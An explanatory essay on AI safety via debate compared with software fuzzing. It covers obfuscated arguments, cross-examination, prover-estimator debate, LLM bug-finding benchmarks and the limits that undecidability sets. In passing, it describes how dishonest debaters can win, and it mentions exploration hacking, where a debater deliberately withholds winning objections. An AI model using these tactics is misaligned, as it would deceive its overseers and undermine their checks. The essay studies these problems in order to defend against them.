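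A judge who rejects all arguments of this type may also reject honest ones, which can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote partial honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and each already had around 20 to 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. In one, an error in any of a large number of claims could have undermined the conclusion. The two sides assigned similar probabilities to the individual claims at the end of each branch, differing at most by about 100 percent to 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

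Honest arguments become this long because experts seldom reach their answers by steps that a layperson can follow. A physicist with years of practice may see the answer quickly, then need dozens of claims to justify it to someone else. The same may apply to AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that even when the version of a computation that an AI system can judge is short, the version a human can judge may be far too long for the system to write out.

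The evidence for this comes from a small group of people and a narrow set of physics puzzles. Nobody had systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. An honest debater may also sometimes convince the judge that a flaw in the honest argument would be easy to find, so that the opponent's failure to name one counts in the argument's favor. Barnes and Christiano accept that this would solve the problem where it works, but they could not see how to make it work in general. An expert may distrust an argument only because problems of this kind usually have cleaner solutions, which is hard to prove to a layperson.

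### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues had already found a good answer to another kind of evasion. Liars often used a vague phrase and gave it whichever meaning suited them. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. The claim is true of the ice alone, but the conclusion follows only if the claim is true of the ice and the air together. Whenever the opponent attacked one part of the argument, the debater switched to the meaning that protected it.

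Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy knows the debate only up to the point where the opponent made the disputed claim, so it can't adjust its answer to a later attack. The questioner may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debater who claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater can reach five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Bob asks an earlier copy of the debater whether "between" includes 5. If the copy says no, then 7 is the only prime in the second range, and Bob challenges that count. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap, and Bob points out that the total counts 5 twice. If its answers vary, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

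Cross-examination has a large effect in theory. Debate between debaters with unlimited computing power can settle the problems in PSPACE, and cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The extension depends on the debaters being copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater therefore knows everything the other knows, including how the other would answer a given question, so Bob can work out in advance which questions will trap Alice.

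A fuzzer has no access to what the programmer knew, such as which function was written in a hurry. If Bob shares Alice's knowledge, and she remembers exaggerating one figure in her argument, he may well know which one. Real models fall short of this assumption, but even a modest overlap in knowledge gives Bob a better starting point than random changes to an input would.

The overlap doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because Alice and Bob both know that one of the 1,024 claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob can question copies of Alice about each claim, and they can answer consistently every time. Barnes and Christiano kept cross-examination in their rules but state that it leaves the problem unsolved.

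It may also make training unstable. A debater does best by giving answers that all of its own copies agree on but that its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. If so, training might never settle down.

### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, which is impractical for long arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduces a design that keeps the argument short. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the bad step, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

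The full account is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate about a yes-or-no question goes as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that depends on how much probability Bob gave to her answer.
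2. Alice bets that Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The rules convert these into a new probability for the larger claim. If Alice bet in the right direction, she gains the difference between the new figure and the old one, and if she bet in the wrong direction, she loses it.
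5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for higher stakes.
6. When a claim is small enough, a person judges it. This judgement takes the place of Bob's new figure in the last bet.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60 percent. Alice bets that this is too low and splits the claim into two parts that must both be true for the claim to hold. If Bob then gives an 85 percent probability that both are true, his figures are inconsistent and Alice gains 0.25 times the stake. If he says 50 percent, she loses 0.10 times the stake.

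The obfuscated argument with one bad step among 1,000 no longer benefits Alice. She can present it as ten claims, each made up of ten smaller claims with ten steps each. Bob knows the answer is wrong, perhaps from a quick test like the one for 91, so he gives it a probability near zero. He says exactly one of the ten claims is false but he can't tell which, so he gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one, and he gives each of its smaller claims a 99 percent chance. She picks one of those, and he gives each of its steps a 99.9 percent chance.

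A person then checks one step. Alice's best hope is to bet that 99.9 percent is too low. She is right 999 times in 1,000 and gains 0.001 each time, but she loses 0.999 the other time. On average she gains nothing, whereas under the older rules she would have won 99.9 percent of these debates.

Alice could profit if she could tell which claims were sound, by betting on those. But Bob can use Alice's abilities when he sets his probabilities, so he can account for anything she can detect. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice could use a pattern to tell his estimates from the truth, the proof corrects the estimates to remove it. After a limited number of corrections, no pattern she could exploit is left. The resulting Bob needs more computation than Alice, but how much more doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find.

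Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this soundness. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can keep her average reward low, even if nobody could find the bad steps in her arguments.

### What honest arguments must be like

The rules also have to reward Alice when she tells the truth. This is harder, because Bob can misuse his new freedom to be vague. Suppose that all ten of Alice's claims are true and her answer needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10 percent chance of being false. He is then off by only ten percentage points on each claim, but his figures imply that her answer is certainly wrong. With 1,000 claims, he would be off by only a tenth of a point on each, and Alice could win almost nothing despite being right.

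Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on getting every detail right. For an argument with ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a doubt of 0.1 about each can make the conclusion certainly false. With 1,000 such claims, ρ is 1,000.

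An argument from many separate pieces of evidence is much more stable. Suppose eight out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most of the studies support it. To overturn this, Bob has to say that two of the eight are wrong. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he has to give each of the eight a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and Alice can win a substantial bet against that figure if the studies are sound. Here ρ is 4, because 4 × 0.25 is 1. It would still be 4 if 800 out of 1,200 studies favoured the drug.

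Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to software. When Alice writes a large change to a program and Bob reviews it, Bob can say where bugs seem likely and ask for tests without finding a bug. Alice then needs enough tests to make the code convincing even if Bob slightly doubts each one. If the code has a fault that neither of them can locate, Bob can keep his probability estimates low, and Alice has no reliable way to prove him wrong.

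If Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every smaller question in it, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average however Bob plays, where d measures how many times she splits the claims. Bob may lie for several rounds, but he eventually has to contradict himself or face the human judgement. Because the stakes grow during the debate, the reward for catching him then outweighs Alice's earlier losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if training reaches a suitable equilibrium and nearly all questions meet both conditions, Alice answers almost all of them correctly. If the conditions fail, her average reward falls below a known threshold, so the people running the training can see that something is wrong.

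The guarantees in the current version, from July 2026, rest on a corrected definition of stability. The original definition used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error.

One of several obstacles to turning the theorem into a working system is the amount of computation Bob may need. The bound on it grows about eightfold with each extra claim that Alice may make at once, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false claims. For the 12 studies, this factor alone is 2^36, or about 69 billion. A real Bob might manage with far less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. This growth is a problem because the most stable arguments tend to combine many pieces of evidence.

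The reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, and training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a clear signal. A random search would need far more, about 250,000 debates to find a single flaw with 12 claims at each level.

A more basic difficulty is that the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. Each correction in the construction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can carry it out on the questions debate is meant for. Training would have to find a good estimator by trial and error, and it could fail, just as it can fail to find a decisive objection. The guarantee also covers only average rewards over many questions, so a liar may still win any single debate.

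Barnes and Christiano asked for a way to tell an honest long argument from an obfuscated one, which prover-estimator debate doesn't provide. If an argument depends on every one of a thousand steps, Alice earns little reward for it, whether or not it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many uncertain judgements. That standard is reasonable for a drug trial or a legal case, but it would also rule out many correct arguments, including most long mathematical proofs, in which a single false step can ruin the result.

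For mathematics, they instead suggest that the debaters write such claims as formal proofs in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. A proof kernel checks every step, so Alice would gain nothing by adding a thousand more steps.

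## What guides the search for a flaw

An honest debater can lose to a false argument because it fails to find the flaw, even when the flaw would take one sentence to state and any judge would accept it. Fuzzers face the same difficulty, since almost all the inputs they try are useless. Coverage feedback helps them by rewarding inputs that get part of the way to a failure, whereas a debater in self-play usually learns only whether it won.

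### Credit for partial progress

Suppose a program crashes on any file that starts with a particular four-byte code. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion (256^4) possible codes. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, or about 50 days at 1,000 runs a second.

Now suppose the program checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A file with the right first byte makes the program run the code that checks the second byte. No earlier file had reached that code, so the fuzzer saves this one and alters copies of it. It now has to guess only the second byte, which takes 256 tries on average. It then finds the third and fourth bytes the same way. With this coverage feedback, finding all four bytes takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average, or about a second, instead of 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 tries.

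This calculation leaves out the choice of which byte to change. If the fuzzer changes one random byte anywhere in a 1,000-byte file, each correct byte takes 256,000 tries and the whole code takes about a million, or 17 minutes. That is still about 4,000 times faster than guessing all four bytes together.

### Where coverage stops helping

The saving disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single operation, because it then runs the same code on a file with three correct bytes as on a file with none. AFL++ can avoid this by splitting the comparison into single-byte comparisons when it compiles the program.

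Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to get past. A checksum is a number that a program calculates from a file's contents and compares with a number stored in the file to detect damage. Almost any change to the file makes the two numbers differ, and the program rejects the file however small the difference. The fuzzer therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer to a match, and a random guess at a 32-bit checksum has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Testers usually turn the check off in the copy they fuzz, while developers who want to defeat fuzzers add similar checks on purpose.

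Coverage also guides a fuzzer toward new code, but the failure may be in code it has already run. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 16-year-old flaw that an AI agent found early this year in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without triggering the flaw. Once a fuzzer has reached a line, coverage does little to guide it toward running that line again with different data.

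Theorem-proving tools use other guides. The SAT solver behind Nitpick, for example, uses contradictions to narrow its search. Suppose it sets variables a and b to true and finds that this forces c to be both true and false. It records that a and b cannot both be true and never tries that combination again. In a formula with 100 variables, this rules out 2^98 assignments, a quarter of the total.

### When only winning counts

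A debater learns much less from losing a debate. Suppose step 413 of Alice's argument is false and Bob attacks step 412. He loses, just as he would have if his objection had been nonsense, and training makes him less likely to attack that part of the argument again.

In the earlier example, Bob had a one-in-a-million chance of using the rare objection in any one debate, so there was about a 90 percent chance that he would never use it in 100,000 debates. More training helps only slowly. After a million debates, there is still a 37 percent chance that he has never used it, and he needs about three million for a 95 percent chance of using it at least once.

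Bob also has to use the objection many times before he learns to use it routinely. A fuzzer saves a successful input and can run it again exactly, whereas training only makes a debater somewhat more likely to repeat what won. Suppose Bob starts with a one-in-a-million chance of using the objection in each debate, and each win makes him 10 percent more likely to use it. He would need a million debates on average before the first use, 909,000 more before the second, 826,000 more before the third, and so on. It would take him about 11 million debates to use it routinely.

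A fuzzer that finds nothing keeps looking. In self-play, one debater usually wins even if neither has found the real flaw, so training reinforces whatever else persuaded the judge. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, for example, very long critiques won almost every debate.

The theorems about debate are therefore only part of a safety argument. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Pfau explains that theory could show that debaters are honest once training has settled on the best strategies, but that developers would need experimental evidence that it has done so. Buhl and colleagues write that they do not yet know how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a debater deliberately avoids winning objections.

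### Shared blind spots

A fuzzer doesn't rely on the programmer's assumptions about input. A programmer who assumes that no surname has more than 50 letters may never test a longer one, but a fuzzer that duplicates blocks of bytes will soon produce one. It isn't completely independent, since people choose its seeds, but it generates inputs without regard to which ones are supposed to be sensible.

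In self-play, Alice and Bob are usually copies of one model. If that model wrongly believes a certain drug is safe during pregnancy, Alice will say so in good faith and Bob will see no reason to object. Running more debates doesn't help, because every debate draws on the same beliefs. Shared weights make honest mistakes like this harder to catch, though they do help against deliberate lies, since Bob may know what Alice exaggerated.

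There is little direct evidence of how much models' blind spots overlap. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), AI agents looked for errors in a collection of programs with formal specifications in Lean. Of 81 flawed entries, GPT-5.4 flagged 76 and Kimi, a model from another company, flagged 62. If their misses had been independent, Kimi should have caught about four of the five entries that GPT-5.4 missed, but it caught only one. Five cases are far too few to measure the overlap, and some of these flaws may be difficult for any model. Still, if models from different companies miss the same flaws, two copies of one model probably do so more often.

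Software testing may lose some of its independence too, as language models write both the programs and the tests. A model that tests a copy's code may overlook the same cases the copy overlooked. But when it tries an input that exposes a bug, the result of the run doesn't depend on either copy's judgment.

### Searching when a computer can check the result

If Bob fails to overturn a false answer in a debate, he may not have found the flaw, or he may have found it and failed to convince the judge. Researchers can study the search separately by using tasks in which a computer checks the counterexample. For example, in *Maestro* (2026), a system in which AI agents write formal proofs, an agent's claim that a statement is false doesn't count until Lean has accepted a proof of the claim. If the statement is about a program, the agent that wrote the code then receives the counterexample so that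 it can fix the bug.

Early results were poor. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested models on 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming competition website. For each program, a model had to produce a valid input that led to a wrong output, and a script checked the output against a correct program's. The best models found counterexamples for fewer than 9 percent of the programs. OpenAI's o3-mini found them for only 9.3 percent even when it could read a correct program, although Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve about 48 percent of the same problems from scratch.

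This result was discouraging for debate because it suggested that a model could know the right answer and still be unable to show what was wrong with a false one. But the gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 48 percent is an estimate from the model's competition rating, not measured on these problems. The researchers also chose wrong programs that were hard to break. They prioritized programs that had passed all the official tests before another competitor broke them, and removed 58 that a random generator could break within a minute.

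In another part of the experiment, the models wrote random searches for counterexamples. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 4.0 percent of the programs when it had to write its own reference solution and on 15.1 percent when its search could compare outputs with a correct program. Without the correct program, many searches stopped at a false counterexample because the model's own solution was wrong. An exact check therefore helps during the search as well as at the end.

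Newer models are much better at finding bugs. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models 77 challenges based on published bug reports from open-source projects. The models could read the code, submit inputs and see what happened, but they could not run a fuzzer on the program being graded, because the researchers wanted to test how well the models understood the code. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 60 challenges. The two smaller models succeeded in only four of the 17 it missed. This is another hint that related models fail on the same problems, though these challenges may just be harder.

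The 78 percent success rate isn't directly comparable with the 9 percent from 2025. Any crash counted toward the 78 percent, whereas Sinha and colleagues had removed the programs that were easy to break. Some of the bug reports may also have been in the models' training data.

### Counterexamples in mathematics

Language models have also found counterexamples that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced one to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The conjecture states that if a map defined by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, the map has an inverse that is also defined by polynomials. The counterexample is a single explicit map in three dimensions, which others can check without knowing how it was found. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026),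 in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that a Lean check appeared on the day of the announcement, and their own Isabelle proof has the same date.

Two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman attributes part of the models' advantage to their ability to pursue difficult lines of attack for longer than people can. In simple exploration tasks, by contrast, models often committed early to a poor option and stayed near it. The models and tasks differ, so a debater could behave either way.

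Famous successes also don't show how often such searches fail. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested OpenAI models on a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers. Each conjecture got up to three passes, and each later pass used a stronger model that could read the earlier attempts. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. The first pass produced 49 of the counterexamples, and the third produced only six, though these tended to be less obvious.

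The reviewer approved 84 percent of the proposed solutions, but it was a new copy of the model that had produced them, so it may have had the same blind spots. No expert checked the results. A model classified about 60 percent of the approved counterexamples from the first two passes as standard examples that a specialist would try early on. Some only exploited loose wording. One "literal counterexample" was a graph with a single point, which whoever posed the conjecture may have meant to exclude. In a debate, Bob could win with an objection like this without helping the judge answer the intended question.

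### Reasoning about where a flaw is likely

These results support the main reason to expect more from a debater than from a fuzzer. A fuzzer alters bytes without regard to their meaning, but a language model can read an argument or a program and identify where its author is likely to have made a mistake. If a debater can narrow a billion possible objections to the hundred that are plausible, the search becomes manageable.

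Shi and colleagues measured how well this kind of reasoning works without feedback. They used AFL++ to find 60 branches deep inside 16 real programs. A branch is a point where a program's next step depends on a condition. A model had to write an input that met the condition at a given branch. In one version, it had only the program's source code. In the other, it could also submit trial inputs and receive a score for each. The score was below 1 if the input followed only part of the right path, 1 if it reached the right function, and 2 if it also met the condition.

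| Model | Success without feedback | Success with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| Mean | 19.3% | 36.4% |

The strongest model reached half of the branches just by reading the code. Feedback helped it solve only three more of the 60 tasks, which could be chance because each model tried each task once. A model that understands the code well may need less guidance. But in 17 of the 27 tasks it still failed with feedback, it had reached the right function and not met the condition. The score is 1 for all such inputs, however close they come, so the model can't use it to tell whether it is getting closer, just as a fuzzer can't when it has to match a checksum.

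These figures depend heavily on the software that connects the model to its tools. All the results in the table come from Claude Code. With a different program, Terminus 2, Qwen3.7-Max failed every task even with feedback. The tests included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues started with the inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours on each of 11 programs. By then, coverage had mostly stopped growing. Five language models then worked on each program for 12 hours, with reports of which code remained untested. They found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, which the researchers confirmed by hand. More fuzzing might have found some of these bugs. The models also looked for wrong behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, so part of their advantage may come from recognising more kinds of failure.

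*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent can target a weakness in a particular program. If the agent suspects that the program fails on networks with separate parts, it tests the smallest such network, two unconnected points. If this confirms the suspicion, it writes code to generate a much larger case.

The agent also attacks programs that compare long texts by calculating a short number, called a hash, from each. Such a program fails if two different texts have the same hash. Two random texts have about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of sharing a 64-bit hash, but for one common type of hash the agent can construct a matching pair mathematically. Expert programmers checked 600 of the generated test cases and found them all valid.

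A debater may be able to reason in the same way about an argument. If Alice claims that a new law will reduce burglary because it did so in another country, Bob can ask whether burglary was already falling there, without first trying random objections. However, the agents that found bugs could usually run their inputs and correct their guesses, while Bob often has nothing to run. The results without feedback, from 1.7 to 50 percent, may therefore be a better guide to his chances of finding a flaw, though they also come from code, where the conditions are precise.

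### Rewarding partial progress in debate

A judge could give debaters something like coverage feedback by rewarding partial progress towards a decisive objection. Suppose the objection depends on four separate insights, and Bob has a 1 in 32 chance of finding each one in a given debate. His chance of finding all four in the same debate is about one in a million. If the judge rewarded each new insight, and Bob kept every insight he had found, he would have all four after about 66 debates on average. Real training would take longer because it makes successful behaviour more likely only gradually, but it could still need vastly fewer debates than waiting for Bob to find all four insights at once.

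The best evidence that this helps during training comes from formal mathematics. *Learning to Disprove* identifies sparse reward as a main obstacle to training models to find counterexamples, because a model gets no reward from hard problems it never solves. To address this, it uses theorems with one condition removed.

If a is positive and b is at least as large as a, then b is positive. Without the condition that a is positive, this theorem is false, and a = −2 and b = −1 is a counterexample. The guess a = −2 and b = 5 fails because b is positive, but it is partly right because it violates the dropped condition, as every counterexample must. In training, a proof of the full counterexample earned a reward of 0.8, and a proof that the dropped condition was violated earned 0.2.

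With this partial credit, the trained models solved about 49 percent of the validation problems on the first try, compared with 43 percent when only full counterexamples earned a reward. With nine tries, the figures were 54 and 47 percent. This gain is useful but modest, much smaller than the difference between 4.3 billion tries and 1,024. In a separate test on 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, the final system solved 222 on the first try, and the best of the other models solved 127.

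Partial credit has little effect if the model never partly succeeds, as happened in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. It can also distract from the goal. *Learning to Disprove* warns that a model might settle for short, easy proofs because the missing condition is often easy to refute, and recommends giving such proofs less weight. A debater could similarly collect small rewards for minor quibbles and never look for the decisive flaw.

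The bigger problem for debate is that a judge would have to award the credit. In mathematics, Lean checked the proofs for both rewards, and in *SWE-Test* the score came from a record of which code had run. A judge of an argument about burglary would have to estimate how close an objection came to a flaw that nobody has found yet. Because the judge would have no record to check the objections against, the debaters would be competing to sound close to the flaw.

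## What it means when no flaw is found

Most searches for a flaw end without finding one, and someone then has to decide what that means. If a fuzzer runs for a week and the program never crashes, the program may have no crashing bugs, or the fuzzer may have missed them. If Bob never finds a decisive objection to Alice's answer, she may be right, or he may have missed the flaw. Undecidability, the fact that no algorithm can answer certain kinds of question correctly in every case, limits both fuzzing and debate, so it does little to distinguish them. They differ more in what happens after an unsuccessful search.

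### What no algorithm can decide

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Rice published in 1953, covers every property that depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it sorts every list correctly. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines, because that depends on the program's text, and a computer can count the lines.

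The theorem allows partial success. A person can prove that one particular routine sorts correctly, and a tool can settle many programs if it may answer "don't know" for the rest. Fuzzers face a related limit. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable, meaning that some input makes the program run it. A fuzzer that has run 60 percent of a program's code therefore can't always tell whether the other 40 percent is reachable.

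Counterexample search can show that a claim has a counterexample, but it can't always show that there is none. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and each check takes a finite time. The computer will eventually reach an exception if there is one, but otherwise it will run forever without proving the conjecture. Logicians call the question "Is there a counterexample?" semi-decidable, because a procedure can confirm every "yes" but not every "no".

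The same holds for crashes, even though some inputs may make a program run forever. A tester can run the first input for one second, then the first two inputs for two seconds each, then the first three for three seconds each, and so on. Any input that causes a crash will eventually run long enough to crash the program.

### When the countermodel is infinite

In first-order logic, a search can find a proof of every valid statement. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, with phrases such as "for every" and "there is". A statement is valid if it is true in every possible structure, and a structure in which it is false is a countermodel. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid statement has a formal proof, so a computer that goes through all possible proofs in order of length will eventually reach it. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that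 no algorithm can decide whether any given statement is valid, so no procedure can also confirm that a countermodel exists whenever there is one.

A countermodel may have to be infinite. An example is this statement about a chess club: "If nobody beats themselves, and if whoever beats a player also beats everyone that player beats, then somebody is unbeaten." It is true of every club with a finite number of members. Under these two conditions, a chain that goes from any member to someone who beats them, and so on, can never return to an earlier member, so it must stop at someone unbeaten. But the statement is false of the whole numbers if "beats" means "is larger than", because every number has a larger one.

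A tool like Nitpick, which looks for small finite countermodels, would try clubs of one, two, three members and so on, and never find a countermodel. A mathematician would easily spot the infinite one, but no general method can spot all of them. When only finite structures matter, as with an actual database, a search can find every countermodel, but Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no proof system can prove exactly the statements that hold in all finite structures.

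The claim therefore determines whether a proof is harder to obtain than a search that finds no flaw. This is as true for people and debaters as it is for software.

### Debate as a finite game

In principle, undecidability does not apply to real computers either, because their memory is finite. A program with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, or about 10^2,466. If it receives no further input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. With unlimited time, someone could run the program and see which happens. In practice the wait is impossible, and *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that the theoretical results still matter for deployed software.

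A debate with a fixed number of turns and a length limit is finite in the same way. If each side makes five statements of 1,000 characters, using a 100-character alphabet, there are 10^20,000 possible transcripts. With a fixed judge, a computer could in principle solve this game as it would solve noughts and crosses. It would find the best final statement in every position, use those results to find the best ninth statement, and work back to the start. The problem is decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

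Solving the game would reveal which debater can win over the judge, but the question under debate may still belong to an undecidable class. Suppose a protocol had a computable judge, a length limit that a computer could work out from the question, and a guarantee that the honest side could always win debates about whether programs sort correctly. A computer could then settle any such question by solving the debate, which would give exactly the algorithm that Rice's theorem rules out. So no protocol of this kind can have that guarantee. (The theorem that debate can reach PSPACE is consistent with this, since every problem in PSPACE is decidable.)

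### Who wins when nobody finds the flaw

At 1,000 runs a second, a fuzzer completes about 600 million runs in a week. If none crashes, it reports that it found nothing. The developers still have to decide whether to release the program, but they know how much testing it has had, and they can order more. Debate training can't wait for more testing, because the training procedure needs a reward for each debater at the end of every debate. The rules must therefore specify who benefits when nobody has found a flaw.

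In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, Alice answers 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. Bob can find the flaw in 180 of the wrong answers. Alice can establish every step of her argument for 400 of the correct answers. Her other 300 correct answers rest on something she can't fully establish during the debate, perhaps an expert's sense of what usually works. The judge in this example recognises every real flaw and every complete argument, which isolates the effect of the default.

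| Default rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stands unless Bob shows a flaw | 700 | 120 |
| The answer falls unless Alice establishes every step | 400 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a missed refutation helps Alice. About 15 percent of the accepted answers are wrong (120 of 820), and training rewards her for each of them. She can improve her results without becoming more honest by giving more of the kinds of wrong answer that Bob fails to refute. Obfuscated arguments do well under this rule because Bob loses even though he knows something is wrong.

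Under the second rule, Bob wins those debates. He no longer needs to find a flaw, and can win 300 debates against correct answers by saying "you haven't shown that". If he raises a false objection, Alice has to find the mistake in it, and it now counts against her if she can't. Training will therefore favour answers that are easy to defend. The zero in the table also depends on the judge being perfect, and a real judge would accept some faulty arguments as complete.

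A protocol can avoid choosing by giving no answer. In the example, it would accept the 400 answers that Alice established, reject the 180 that Bob refuted, and withhold judgement on the other 420. Buhl and colleagues rely on this for prover-estimator debate, which gives no answer when small changes in the claims' probabilities would change the conclusion. They consider giving no answer safe, but warn that the method would be of little use if it did so on many important questions.

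Withholding judgement protects the user but does not solve the problem in training, where the debaters still need a reward for each of the 420 undecided answers, 300 of them correct and 120 wrong. If each side gets half a point, Alice gets as much for an unrefuted wrong answer as for a correct answer she can't establish. Any other fixed reward has the same effect. The default reward determines which mistakes training produces, but it can't separate true answers from false ones when the debate has produced no evidence that distinguishes them.

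For especially important outputs, Buhl and colleagues suggest repeating the debate. In their scenario, an AI agent works in an isolated data centre and produces a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if every debate ends in its favour. If each debate wrongly passed a false paper 10 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, only one false paper in 10 billion would pass ten debates. But if no debater could find the flaw, the paper could pass all ten. Repeating the debate also rejects more sound papers. If each debate wrongly rejected 5 percent of them, again with independent errors, ten debates would reject about 40 percent.

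### Measuring a clean record

Testers who find no failures can still estimate how often the program would fail if they continued. The simplest method uses only the number of clean runs. If a program fails on a fraction p of random inputs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so after n runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

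After a million runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is three per million runs. If the true rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 percent of the time, which is not the same as a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower. A program that people use a billion times a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still be within this bound. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take three billion clean runs, or about 35 days at 1,000 runs a second.

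The calculation assumes that the oracle recognises every failure, but in a debate Bob may miss the flaw in a false answer. If he exposes only 60 percent of false answers, the upper bound on their rate after a million debates with none exposed is 3/(0.6 × 1,000,000), or five per million. If he finds the flaw in only one false answer in 1,000, as with the obfuscated arguments described earlier, the bound rises to 3,000 per million. If he never finds it, the debates provide no bound.

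The 3/n rule depends only on the number of runs, so it gives the same figure for a program that did something new every few seconds and one that did nothing new for days. The Good–Turing estimate accounts for new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of runs. If a fuzzer has made 1,000,000 runs and seen 50 paths through the program exactly once, the estimated chance that the next run follows a new path is 50/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

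To see why this works, suppose a run picked at random from the million had come last. It would have revealed a new path only if no other run followed the same path, which is true of 50 of the million runs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and his assistant I.J. Good developed such estimates in connection with their work on the German navy's Enigma cipher.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses methods from ecology to estimate the chance that further fuzzing will discover something new. When an ecologist samples insects in a rain forest, the number of species caught only once is a good clue to how many remain unseen. Böhme proposes that, in fuzzing, the difficulty of finding the rarest known behaviours similarly indicates how rare the unknown ones are. He tested several ecological estimators on six programs, over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing with AFL, and found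 that their bias was reasonably low and fell as the number of inputs grew. A client could therefore ask for testing to continue until the estimated chance of a new discovery fell below, say, one in 100 million.

### From new behaviour to new bugs

The estimated chance of new behaviour is useful for judging residual risk, which Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define as the probability that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found yet. They place it in a chain of three quantities:

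residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

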